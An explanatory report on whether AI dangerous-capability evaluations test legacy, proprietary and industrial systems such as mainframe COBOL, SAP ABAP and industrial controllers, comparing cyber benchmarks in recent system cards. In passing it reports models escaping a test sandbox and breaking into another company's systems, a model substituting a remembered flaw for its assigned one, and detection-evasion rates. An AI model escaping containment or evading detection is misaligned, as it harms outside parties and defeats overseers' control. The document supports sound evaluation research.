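# Do dangerous-capability evaluations of AI cover legacy and proprietary systems?

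## The systems in question and how AI models are tested for danger

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. AI companies run these evaluations before they release a model, and several governments have institutes that run their own. Cyberattacks are one of the main harms they test for. Testers give the model hacking tasks, count how many it completes, and use the result to help decide how strict its safeguards should be.

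Every hacking task needs a target, and Linux servers and web applications are convenient ones because anyone can copy them for free and thousands of security researchers know how they work. Banks, tax offices, factories and power grids also depend on legacy and proprietary systems, which few people understand and for which little public code exists. If a model could help someone attack these systems but no test included them, the test results would understate the danger.

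### COBOL and the mainframe

COBOL, short for Common Business-Oriented Language, dates from 1959. Programmers used it to write software for payrolls, account ledgers and benefit claims, and much of that software still runs on mainframes, the large central computers of banks, insurers and governments. This software is the standard example of a legacy system, which is old technology that stays in use because replacing it is costly or risky.

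The firmest figures come from the US government. Congress's audit office, the GAO, reviewed 69 old federal systems in *Information Technology* (2025) and identified the 11 most in need of replacement. Eight of the 11 use outdated programming languages, and seven have known security weaknesses. The two Treasury systems on the list are 59 and 51 years old. Both run on COBOL and assembly code (a notation one step above machine instructions), and fewer and fewer people can maintain them. The tax service's Individual Master File, the authoritative record of individual taxpayers' accounts, was already about 60 years old at the time of GAO's *Information Technology* (2023). Its modernisation was still under way in April 2026, and Government Executive (2026) noted that the file touches hundreds of other tax applications.

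The Social Security Administration (SSA) had more than 60 million lines of COBOL in 2016, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Modernizing Social Security's Information Technology Infrastructure* (2016). The same office's *Legacy Systems Modernization and Movement to Cloud Services* (2024) found that the agency had no approved strategy for replacing its legacy systems and no adequate process for identifying and tracking them. An outsider would therefore struggle to learn what a realistic test should imitate.

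Research has also measured the economic harm when such systems falter. Every US state once ran its unemployment benefits on COBOL, and 22 had stopped using it by 2020, when the pandemic caused a surge in claims in every state. Navarrete (2026), in *COBOLing Together UI Benefits*, compared the two groups. Card spending fell 2.8 percentage points further in the COBOL states, and the share of claims delayed by more than 70 days rose by 2.1 points. The language itself probably wasn't the cause, since the same systems had coped well in ordinary times and Navarrete treats COBOL as a marker for antiquated systems in general.

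The evidence for banks is thinner. A 2021 review by Britain's financial regulator, reported by S&P Global, covered only 23 firms. Of these, 33% relied mostly on legacy infrastructure and 58% used it for some functions. "Legacy" there meant any outdated technology, not just COBOL. In a consultancy's overview, *Navigating the "Golden Twenties" of core system transformation*, Eistert and Kolb (2026) describe large private banks as the first to move to newer systems and say that savings banks and life insurers have kept their mainframes longer.

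Articles about COBOL usually quote much larger numbers. Fortune (2023), citing the IT company OpenText, put the code still in use at between 220 billion and 800 billion lines. COBOLworx, in *HackaDay on “The Inevitable Return of COBOL”*, traces the 220 billion to the vendor Micro Focus and adds that it conflicts with other numbers from the time. Increment's *It’s COBOL all the way down* attributes the claim that 95 percent of cash-machine transactions pass through COBOL to companies that maintain COBOL systems. Cobsolete, an undated blog whose author plainly dislikes the language, traces many such figures to a 1997 survey of 421 mainframe users. It says the totals for lines of code came from misreading an estimate that fixing the Y2K bug would cost 300 billion dollars, at one dollar a line. This is one author's reconstruction and may be wrong in places. But a range of 220 to 800 billion is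 too wide to treat as a measurement, and the official counts establish COBOL's importance without it.

Little of this code is public, because the banks and government agencies that own it have good reason to keep it private. *COBOL-Coder* (2026), a paper on adapting AI models to COBOL, therefore treats it as a low-resource language, meaning one with so little public code to learn from that models do systematically worse in it. The systems the code runs on are also proprietary. IBM describes its mainframe as a single stack of interlocking parts, including the operating system, transaction software, databases and access controls, and insists that modernising is difficult because of this stack and not because of the language. IBM has an interest in saying so, since it sells the stack and was arguing against translating programs away from it. Even so, a test that consists of COBOL programs on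 an ordinary computer leaves out most of the mainframe.

### ABAP and SAP

The German company SAP sells software that firms use to run their accounts, purchasing, stock and payroll. SAP writes much of this software in its own language, ABAP, which customers also use to adapt the software to their business. Those adaptations stay inside the firms that paid for them. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for ABAP Code Generation* (Wallraven, Westenberger and colleagues, 2026) quotes staff of SAP and the chipmaker NVIDIA, who call ABAP "a closed-source and low-resource language" in which general commercial models often get the syntax wrong. This is plausible, but the support for it is two blog posts, one of them from people working on a remedy, rather than a count of publicly available ABAP code.

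ABAP programs also need SAP's runtime environment, so a tester can run a model's answer only on a machine that has it. SAP publishes a trial version, however, and Wallraven and colleagues automated their whole experiment on it.

### Controllers and the languages they run

A programmable logic controller, or PLC, is a rugged industrial computer that reads sensors and controls machinery. It repeats a loop in which a sensor measures something, such as the level in a tank, the PLC compares the reading with a target value, and a valve or motor acts to correct any difference. PLCs run car assembly lines and handle local control within larger systems such as refineries and water networks.

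An international standard, also published by the British standards body BSI, defines the main languages for these machines. Structured Text is a text-based language that resembles Pascal. Ladder diagram, or ladder logic, is graphical and looks like an electrical relay drawing, with rungs that conduct or do not. Control Design's *Ladder diagram remains first choice for PLC programming* (2025) explains that ladder logic persists because maintenance technicians can read it when a machine stops at night. Engineers use it for on-off logic and often for safety functions, while Structured Text is becoming more popular among younger staff who grew up with text-based programming.

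Public examples are scarce partly because machine builders either keep the source code or give it to the customer, and because some controllers sit behind firewalls for years without anybody touching them. Ladder diagrams have a further disadvantage because they are drawings, and the tools programmers use to store and share code work better with text. A model's training data may therefore include a good deal of Structured Text but very few ladder programs.

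### The wider plant and grid

PLCs belong to a larger class called operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, as opposed to office IT. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), the US government's reference work, reports that OT is found in all 16 sectors that the United States counts as critical infrastructure. At an electrical substation, for example, protective relays monitor the lines and can act by themselves, and a local unit gathers their readings. A distant control centre collects data from many such sites and sends commands back. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA). Pipelines, railways and waterworks use it too.

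OT is obscure for several reasons. Many of its communication protocols are proprietary. A single vendor often provides support, and its contract may forbid the owner from installing other companies' security software. Equipment lasts 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office computers, so a plant may contain devices whose documentation is no longer available. But Stouffer and colleagues describe OT as becoming steadily more like IT, as standard operating systems and internet protocols replace older, specialised ones. Ordinary hacking skills, whether a person's or a model's, therefore apply to part of any modern industrial network.

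### What an evaluation measures

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a capability dangerous only if it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. An evaluation should therefore specify the harmful outcome, who is attempting it, what they already have, which bottleneck the model removes, and what obstacles remain. Evaluators rarely address all of these at once, and they work with a few formats.

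- **Question sets** are the cheapest. The model answers questions about, for instance, network security, and testers report the share it gets right. This measures knowledge, and a question about a PLC requires no PLC.
- **Capture-the-flag tasks** are self-contained hacking exercises. The model receives a deliberately flawed program or machine and succeeds if it retrieves a hidden piece of text, the flag. Grading is automatic, so testers can run hundreds.
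- **Cyber ranges** are simulated networks on which a model must chain many steps into a whole attack. Testers record how far it gets, and how often it reaches the end.
- **Uplift trials** put people back in the picture. Some participants attempt a task with the model and others without it, and the testers compare the groups.

In a capture-the-flag task or on a cyber range, the model usually works alone inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A better scaffold or more time can raise the same model's score, so a failure shows only that the model failed with that scaffold in the time allowed.

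Uplift is the rise in a person's chance of success at a harmful task when they have the model, compared with the tools they had before:

U = P(success with the model) − P(success without it)

A capture-the-flag score is relevant only to the first term. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the model added anything to what a search engine and a free hacking tool would have provided.

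Published results often use another unit, such as an odds ratio, which can mislead. CSIS cites a biology study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, that ratio would mean about 34% with the model, an uplift of 24 points. If 1% had succeeded, it would mean about 4.5%, an uplift of three and a half points. U also depends on the task, so it can differ between writing a plan and carrying it out. A laboratory trial with 153 participants found that mid-2025 models had no significant effect on completing a multi-stage procedure.

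Few attackers know legacy and industrial systems, so P(success without the model) is low for nearly everyone, which leaves a lot of room for uplift. But people know little about these systems because public material is scarce, and that scarcity may also limit what the model has learned. In that case, P(success with the model) is also low and the difference is small. General reasoning about AI progress can't show which effect is larger, so it has to be measured.

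Developers then compare the results with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they have promised stronger safeguards. The developer judges whether the model has reached a threshold and reports its reasoning in a system card, the document it publishes alongside the model. A coverage gap is a kind of system or task that matters for risk and that no evaluation tests, or none tests separately. Such a gap does the most damage when the developer concludes that the model has *not* reached a threshold, because a model's failure on the tests is evidence of safety only for the kinds of target the tests include. Once a developer has declared the threshold crossed on other evidence, the gap matters less for that decision, though it still matters for knowing which kinds of misuse to watch for.

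Some gaps in testing are deliberate. CSIS argues that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks or real crises and, given recent containment failures, should not try to. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its internal cyber evaluations had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. Any proposal to connect a model under test to working industrial equipment has to account for the risk of a similar escape.

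### Writing code and attacking systems

Much of the research on COBOL, ABAP and PLC languages measures whether a model can write code that compiles and does what the task specified. Attacking a system that runs such code takes different skills. An intruder has to get in, gain permissions, find the right machine and avoid notice, and may do all of this without writing anything in the system's own language. A model that is poor at ladder logic could still help someone break into a factory, since modern plants contain plenty of standard computers. A model could also write excellent COBOL but lack any knowledge of mainframe access controls.

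The skills overlap at one point, because an attacker who wants a particular effect, such as a quietly altered payment or a process that misbehaves in a chosen way, has to understand what the existing program does. In a plant, understanding the program is not enough. Stouffer and colleagues observe that predicting physical effects often requires experts in the control system and experts in the physical process to talk to each other. A good score on a coding benchmark is therefore evidence that one barrier has weakened, but it doesn't show how strong the others remain.

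### Three senses of "covered"

When a developer or an institute reports that it has tested a model's cyber abilities, the tests may cover a given technology in any of three senses.

A technology may be *tested directly*, meaning that the evaluation includes tasks on it and reports a result for them, for example that the model solved four of ten controller tasks.

It may be *tested as part of a larger exercise, without a separate result*. Suppose a suite has 50 equally weighted tasks, one of which involves a PLC, and the developer publishes only the total. A model that goes from failing the PLC task to solving it gains two percentage points, the same as for one more web task, so the published score contains almost no information about the PLC. The problem can be worse in a cyber range. If the industrial equipment comes at the end of the attack, a model that gets stuck in the office network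 never reaches it, and its failure is not evidence about its skill with the equipment.

A technology's coverage may instead be *inferred from general scores*. No test involved the technology, and the evaluators reason that a model will be about as good at hacking a mainframe, for example, as it is at hacking in general. The inference may well be sound, but it depends on how closely the two abilities are correlated, and only direct tests on at least some of the unusual systems can show that.

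## What published cyber evaluations test

Anthropic and OpenAI describe their cyber evaluations in enough detail for an outsider to list the targets. Most are open-source programs, and a large share are parts of web browsers. The system cards for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) describe one test on a simulated industrial system, which a government institute ran. Neither company names a mainframe, a COBOL program or an SAP installation among the targets.

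### Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports results for five cyber tests and compares them with those of Mythos 5, a stronger model. Anthropic switched its safeguards off for the tests, so the scores measure what the models can do without them, which is more than an ordinary customer can get. Organisations must apply for access to the Mythos models. The public gets Fable, the same underlying model with safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

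Four of the five tests are about exploits. An exploit is code or input that uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its owner never intended. The most serious kind lets an attacker run any code on the machine.

ExploitBench consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' JavaScript code. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, and has to build an exploit. Automatic checkers award up to 16 points for progress. Opus 5 averaged 10.14 points and Mythos 5 10.80 in the version of the test where the scaffold prompted the model to continue if it stopped early.

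The OSS-Fuzz evaluation is named after a Google project that feeds malformed input to open-source programs to see whether they crash. Anthropic uses about 830 entry points in 228 of those programs. The model gets a fully patched copy and no hint of where a flaw might be, so it has to find one before it can exploit it.

The Firefox 147 test is narrower and targets only the browser's JavaScript engine. Anthropic built it with Mozilla, Firefox's maker, from crashes that an earlier Claude model had found in version 147. The model being tested gets five attempts in each of 50 crash categories to turn a crash into an exploit. The test leaves out the browser's sandbox, which keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer, so a success is not a full break-in.

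ExploitGym is the largest of the five, with 869 known flaws. Of these, 502 are in ordinary programs, 181 are in V8, and 186 are in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 when each had two hours per flaw. One weakness in the scoring is that the model under test also judged whether its own exploit had used the intended flaw.

CyScenarioBench is the only one of the five in which the target is an organisation's network rather than a single program. The security company Irregular wrote it, basing the scenarios on real incidents. The model must plan and carry out a multi-stage attack on networks with defensive monitoring and simulated employees. Anthropic ran nine scenarios. Irregular keeps their contents private so that they don't end up in training data, and names such as "catfish" and "identity_crisis" don't indicate what equipment the networks contain.

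The scores, with those of the older Opus 4.8 for comparison, were as follows.

| Test | What the score counts | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets with any result | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147 | Complete exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| CyScenarioBench | Average solve rate | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

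Opus 5 is about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws and clearly worse at exploiting them. Both can do far more than models could shortly before. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies such risks, reports that Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit for the same Firefox engine only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview, an early Mythos model, did so 181 times.

Anthropic used these results to choose safeguards. The thresholds it formally assesses in the card concern chemical and biological weapons and automated AI research. For cyber, it instead compared models. It judged that Opus 5 was stronger than Opus 4.8 and in some cases approached Mythos 5, so it gave Opus 5 roughly the same safeguards as Fable 5. The choice of targets therefore matters, because a ranking on browser engines might not hold elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute also tested Opus 5 on three simulated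 networks, and on the industrial one Opus 5 completed more steps on average than Mythos 5, which is one sign that the ranking changes on other targets.

Opus 5's safeguards differ from Fable's in one way that matters for proprietary systems. Opus 5 will help anyone look for flaws in source code, but Anthropic blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which most commercial software reaches its users. Anthropic reasons that attackers often lack the source code that defenders usually have. This reasoning applies better to a bank's COBOL or a firm's ABAP add-ons than to open-source software, whose source anyone can read. It doesn't hold if the attacker is an insider or has stolen the code.

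### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes two of the same tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, while Mythos 5 earned 78% of the available points. The two figures aren't directly comparable, and some of the difference may come from the scoring. OpenAI allowed five attempts per flaw and gave full marks if any one ended in complete control, whereas Anthropic based its percentage on three randomly chosen attempts.

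OpenAI also suspects that its figure is too high, because the flaws were public and Astra may have learned about them in training. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different published flaw in V8 and exploited that instead. OpenAI then made a new version of the test with 20 flaws that became public only after Astra's knowledge cutoff (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra still took full control much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered two previously unreported flaws in V8. So memory doesn't explain Astra's skill with V8, though it may have helped with the perfect score.

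Another test, SEC-bench Pro, has 183 flaws in the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox. SEC-bench Pro, ExploitGym and the two versions of ExploitBench contain 1,113 items in total, and 425 of these (38%) are flaws in JavaScript engines, a single component of web browsers. The rest are flaws in the Linux kernel and in open-source programs written in C and C++. Some flaws may appear in more than one test.

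SRE-Bench comes closer to the problem proprietary systems pose because it tests reverse engineering, or working out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. Someone attacking a vendor's industrial controller would probably face this task. The benchmark has 262 compiled files made from 19 programs that its developers wrote privately. Some of them are firmware, the software built into a device. With four attempts at each file, Astra fully solved 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 68.7%.

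OpenAI gives no separate score for firmware, but Astra failed on only about two of the 262 files, so it must have solved nearly all the firmware unless there was very little of it. But the programs are in C, C++, Go and Rust, and a model that can reverse-engineer a C program won't necessarily understand a ladder diagram or know which valve it controls.

The last of OpenAI's automated tests, Sandbox Bench, has 22 tasks on software similar to what OpenAI uses internally: programs that run code, programs that read files, and proxies that control outgoing network traffic. Astra succeeded on ten and Sol on one.

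### The targets side by side

The table lists every cyber capability test in the two cards, including those that outside testers ran. "None named" means that the published description mentions no legacy, proprietary or industrial system, though the test may still include one. For example, the 228 programs in OSS-Fuzz could well include a library for an industrial protocol, whose result would appear only as part of the total.

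| Test | Models | Target software | Size | Legacy, proprietary or industrial target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Opus 5, Mythos 5, Astra | V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine | 41 known flaws | No |
| ExploitBench, internal version | Astra | V8 | 20 recent flaws | No |
| SEC-bench Pro | Astra | JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox | 183 known flaws | No |
| Firefox 147 | Opus 5, Mythos 5 | Firefox's JavaScript engine | 50 crash categories, 250 attempts | No |
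| OSS-Fuzz | Opus 5, Mythos 5 | Open-source programs | About 830 entry points in 228 projects | None named |
| ExploitGym | Opus 5, Mythos 5, Astra | Ordinary programs, V8, Linux kernel | 869 known flaws (502, 181 and 186) | None named |
| SRE-Bench | Astra | Compiled programs without source code | 262 files from 19 programs | Privately written code, some of it firmware; nothing industrial named |
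| Sandbox Bench | Astra | Code runtimes, file parsers, network proxies | 22 tasks | None named; OpenAI withholds the products |
| Expert-led trials | Astra | A browser and an operating system | 2 targets | None named; OpenAI withholds the products |
| CyScenarioBench | Opus 5, Mythos 5, Astra | Simulated networks | 9 scenarios for the Claude models, 10 for Astra | None named |
| FrontierCyber | Astra | Phones, routers, databases, hosted services, software libraries | 226 challenges | Commercial devices; nothing legacy or industrial named |
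| Atomic Challenges | Astra | Short tasks on networks, software flaws and evading detection | 22 tasks | None named |
| UK institute's ranges | Opus 5, Mythos 5 | Simulated networks | 3 ranges | Yes, one industrial control system |

Only the industrial range is "covered" in the sense of being tested directly with a separate result. Firmware and any industrial library in OSS-Fuzz are covered in the second of the three senses, because their results are reported only as part of a total. For mainframes, COBOL and SAP, readers can only infer capability from the general scores in the two cards.

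The grading also limits what the exploit tests can detect. Anthropic's scale for OSS-Fuzz runs from a memory error that crashes the program to control over what the program does next. Memory errors are common in C and C++, and software can detect them automatically. But a business system with sound code can still be open to fraud because, for example, a clerk's account has permissions it shouldn't have. Finding such a flaw would earn a model no points on OSS-Fuzz. CyScenarioBench may reward this skill because it tests whole operations, but its contents are private.

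The tests change quickly because models outgrow them. Google DeepMind's 2025 suite had 50 challenges across the phases of an attack. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the best models scored near zero on the hard level of Irregular's own short tasks until mid-2025, then reached roughly 60% by late autumn. Anthropic has since dropped CyberGym, and OpenAI has dropped CVE-Bench and its internal capture-the-flag tasks, in each case because the best models were close to the maximum score. Scores near the maximum hide differences between models. The research organisation Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview looked similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on several older benchmarks even though it was much better at developing exploits, a difference that showed up on ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

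The replacements are harder, and some are broader. ExploitGym, for example, covers more kinds of program than CyberGym did. But their designers wanted to distinguish the strongest models from one another, and a harder task in V8 does that as well as a first task on a mainframe. This process gives developers no reason to add unusual systems, so a suite can go through several generations without getting any closer to covering them.

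These target lists date from July to September 2026. In its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again used ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym, and Mythos 5.1 scored well ahead of Opus 5 on almost all the tests. Mythos 5.2 followed in November with stronger bug hunting, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Higher scores on the same targets wouldn't extend the tests' coverage to other systems. The earlier lists don't show whether the cards for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 add an industrial, SAP or mainframe target.

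### "Hardened real-world critical systems"

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. It can, with no help from people, find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) of every degree of severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a broad goal. "Hardened" means that the owner has added protections beyond the basic ones.

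OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High, a lower level than Critical. It first announced that it couldn't rule out Critical for Astra because the preliminary results were so strong. On 1 September 2026, it concluded that Astra had become its first model to reach Critical.

OpenAI's evidence about "critical systems" concerns software such as browsers and operating systems, which is critical in the sense that so much else depends on it, though the phrase might suggest power stations and payment networks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says more plainly that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems" without step-by-step guidance. This description omits the word "critical" and fits the evidence better than the original wording does.

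The main evidence comes from two trials that OpenAI's own experts supervised. They chose a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, both hardened, and told Astra to find unknown flaws and break in. Astra had the source code, web access, ordinary research tools and up to 64 copies of itself. The experts could step in for safety and check results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research.

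In the browser trial, Astra produced a working exploit in 29 hours. The experts then realised that the test copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the public release, which took another 12 hours. The result was a complete compromise, in which opening a file in the browser let Astra run commands on the computer itself. In the operating-system trial, Astra took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's account into one with full control.

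These are impressive results against software that professionals work hard to defend, and they go well beyond benchmarks that remove the sandbox. They are weaker evidence for the word "many", since there were only two targets. The human role was small, but somebody had to notice the missing protections and ask for a second try. Astra also had the source code of both targets, which an attacker facing a vendor's controller normally wouldn't have. The SRE-Bench result suggests that lacking source code is a smaller obstacle for Astra than it was for earlier models.

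### Irregular's outside assessment

OpenAI also asked Irregular to test Astra. Irregular is an outside tester, but it works with both OpenAI and Anthropic and so has an interest in staying on good terms with them. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the largest improvement is on FrontierCyber, where Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

FrontierCyber has the most varied targets of any suite in either card. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes challenges that each present a real system, such as a physical phone, a router or a database, with a fixed goal and starting position. Nobody plants a flaw or tells the model where to look. The model succeeds by obtaining a hidden value that it can access only by reaching the goal, so nobody has to judge whether it succeeded. Some challenges use an old version with known flaws, and Irregular marks these separately because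 they test a different skill.

Astra's successes included zero-days in a widely used open-source database, in a common browser's JavaScript engine (with the sandbox turned off) and on an up-to-date phone. These results support OpenAI's claim that Astra's ability extends beyond one or two products. But Astra solved none of the seven challenges Irregular had rated Elite, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

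That last finding seems to conflict with a threshold that mentions "hardened" systems. The two companies may define the term differently, with "fully hardened" as the stricter standard. The conditions may also have differed, since OpenAI let Astra spend more than a day on one browser with dozens of helpers, while Irregular had 226 challenges to get through. Irregular's results therefore neither contradict nor reproduce OpenAI's trials, and the only public evidence on the hardest targets is OpenAI's own account.

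Irregular estimates how hard each challenge will be before any model attempts it, using clues such as the programming language, the strength of the defences and how much scrutiny the system has already had. Success rates did not fall steadily as estimated difficulty rose. Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones, while Sol's rates rose slightly, from 14% to 15% to 17%. Irregular acknowledges that its estimates are rough and revises them after the runs. If specialists can't reliably predict how hard a database or phone will be for a model, guesses about how it would do against a mainframe deserve less confidence.

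Irregular's other two suites test whole scenarios and individual skills. On the first, CyScenarioBench, Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol, and it solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. This is the evidence most relevant to the second route to Critical, which concerns whole attacks. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* explains that the company introduced scenario tests because a real operation requires many linked steps, and that no model it had tried at that time could solve the new suite. On the second, the Atomic Challenges, Astra succeeded in every attempt at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% of the time at evading detection, about the same as Sol. This is one of the more reassuring results in the assessment, because stealth would matter in a bank or a control room where people watch for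 unusual activity.

None of this required a factory or a mainframe, but OpenAI still declared the threshold crossed and delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. The gap therefore matters mainly for judging whether those safeguards work equally well for every kind of target. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, and Sol refused 59%. *Path to Astra* doesn't break these results down by type of system, so outsiders can't tell whether Astra refuses harmful requests about controllers as reliably as those about browsers.

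### Why test suites favour open-source software

The simplest reason is that free software is cheaper and easier to test than physical devices. A tester can run as many copies of V8 or Linux as the hardware allows. Each of Anthropic's 250 attempts on Firefox began from the same state, which is easy to arrange with software. To test phones and routers, Irregular needed racks of devices, a way to reset each one, and tight control over what the devices could connect to. Testing industrial controllers would require at least that much, plus some substitute for the machinery they control.

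Open-source maintainers also publish records of old flaws and their repairs, often with an input that triggers the flaw. ExploitGym draws on such records for Chrome and Linux, and on collections of crashes in smaller programs. With the faulty version, the repaired version and the input, a test designer knows that the task is possible and can check solutions automatically. A bank's private COBOL code has no comparable public record, so the designer would have to write a realistic system, plant flaws in it and find someone who could confirm that they resemble real ones.

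Even with these advantages, grading can go wrong. OpenAI found that SEC-bench Pro's public grader couldn't always trace a crash to its true cause, which artificially limited scores, so OpenAI had another AI agent examine each solution. If grading is this difficult for two of the most closely studied programs in the world, a first attempt at grading attacks on an obscure system would need a lot of checking.

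Safety is probably another reason to choose test targets other than industrial controllers. A strong model may discover a real zero-day during a test, as Astra did several times. OpenAI and Irregular report such flaws to whoever maintains the software, and a browser maker can send users a fix quickly. Industrial plants replace equipment slowly and can't easily stop a process to update it, so a tester who found a new flaw in a common controller might have to keep it secret for a long time.

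Testing models on browsers is also a sensible way to find the upper limit of their ability. Expert attackers and defenders have fought over V8 for years, so a model that can exploit a new flaw there has shown a very high level of skill. Browser tests can't show whether that skill carries over to a plant.

The same openness means that the solutions may already be in a model's training data, which is the main weakness of these tests. Irregular built FrontierCyber partly for this reason. Legacy and proprietary targets would reduce the problem, since a model is unlikely to have memorised flaws in code that was never public. Irregular plans to add embedded systems (computers built into other equipment) to FrontierCyber. That broad category includes industrial controllers, although Irregular doesn't name them.

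### Tests that nobody publishes

A developer may have tested a target that its system card doesn't mention. OpenAI withheld the names of the browser and operating system that Astra broke into, and of the software in Sandbox Bench, because some copies might still be vulnerable. A developer that had broken into a power-grid controller would have a stronger reason for secrecy, and might leave the exercise out of its card entirely.

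At least some testing happens out of public view. *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software during testing* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in June that tests with Anthropic's Mythos had exposed flaws in secret government systems. These may have included legacy systems, since American agencies still run programs in COBOL and assembly code, but this is a guess. Proprietary software has certainly been tested, since *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in the Mythos Preview system card, reports that the model found zero-days in both closed-source and open-source programs. Anthropic gave access only to vetted partners, who can test the model on their own systems without disclosing the results.

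That the cards don't mention mainframes is some evidence that mainframe results played no part in the decisions to release these models. A developer that had relied on such a result could have mentioned it in general terms, just as OpenAI mentions firmware without naming the device. The omission is much weaker evidence about what the companies' security teams, their partners or intelligence agencies have tried.

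Any secret tests would have limited value to a bank or grid operator. It couldn't check whether the target resembled its own equipment, or compare successive models to see whether the danger is growing.

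## Benchmarks on ABAP, COBOL and mainframe code

University researchers and software companies wrote most of the public tests of AI models on ABAP and COBOL to find out whether models can help maintain old systems, so the tests measure ordinary programming. They are still relevant to dangerous capabilities because they show how well models handle languages with little public code.

Many of these tests report a score called pass@1, the percentage of tasks for which the model's first program passes every test case:

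pass@1 = 100 × (tasks whose first program passes every test case) ÷ (all tasks)

A program that passes five test cases out of six counts as a failure. A related score, pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of k programs passes. The difference between pass@1 and pass@k depends on how a model's successes are spread across tasks. If a model has a 20% chance on every task and its attempts are independent, its pass@1 is 20% and its pass@5 is 67%. If it always solves the same fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, both scores are 20%.

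Three of the benchmarks below also share problems from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises published in 2021. One exercise is to check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The exercises are simple and widely known, so a model that solves one in Python but fails it in COBOL probably has trouble with COBOL rather than the problem. This makes HumanEval useful for measuring skill in a language. But because the three benchmarks share problems, agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

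### The ABAP study

Wallraven and colleagues adapted all 164 exercises to ABAP and added 16 SAP tasks that involve processing database tables, for a total of 180. They tested eight models on them in August and September 2025 and published the results in January 2026.

In each run, a script sent the model a task with instructions to write a complete ABAP class, a self-contained unit of code. The script installed the class on an SAP server, which checked the syntax and then ran unit tests, small programs that compare the output with known answers. If anything failed, the script sent the error message back with a request for a corrected version, up to five times. Wallraven and colleagues ran each model ten times on every task, for a total of 1,800 runs per model. The table gives the percentage of runs that had succeeded by each stage.

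| Model | First try | After 1 round of feedback | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 41.8 | 68.6 | 77.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.1 | 41.5 | 63.2 | 74.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.4 | 13.6 | 35.3 | 46.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.1 | 12.9 | 24.4 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 11.7 | 16.2 | 19.3 | 20.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 | 12.2 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 6.0 | 8.5 | 11.7 | 13.0 |
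| Codestral 22B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

First-try scores were a poor guide to what a model could do with feedback. GPT-OSS-120B started far behind Qwen3-Coder but ended with more than twice Qwen3-Coder's score, so reporting only the first try would have reversed their ranking. Codestral's score of zero is weak evidence of how well it writes ABAP, because it mixed explanations into its code and the script often couldn't separate them.

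Feedback helped so much because most errors were in syntax. About 85% of GPT-5's errors appeared at the syntax check and 15% in the unit tests. The server's error messages give a model information about ABAP that it may not have learned in training, which partly makes up for the shortage of public code.

The compiler may not account for the whole improvement. The models also saw the results of failed unit tests, which a programmer would have only if somebody had already written the tests. And a model with six tries would do better than a model with one, even without error messages. Wallraven and colleagues had no comparison group that retried without feedback, so their results can't separate these effects.

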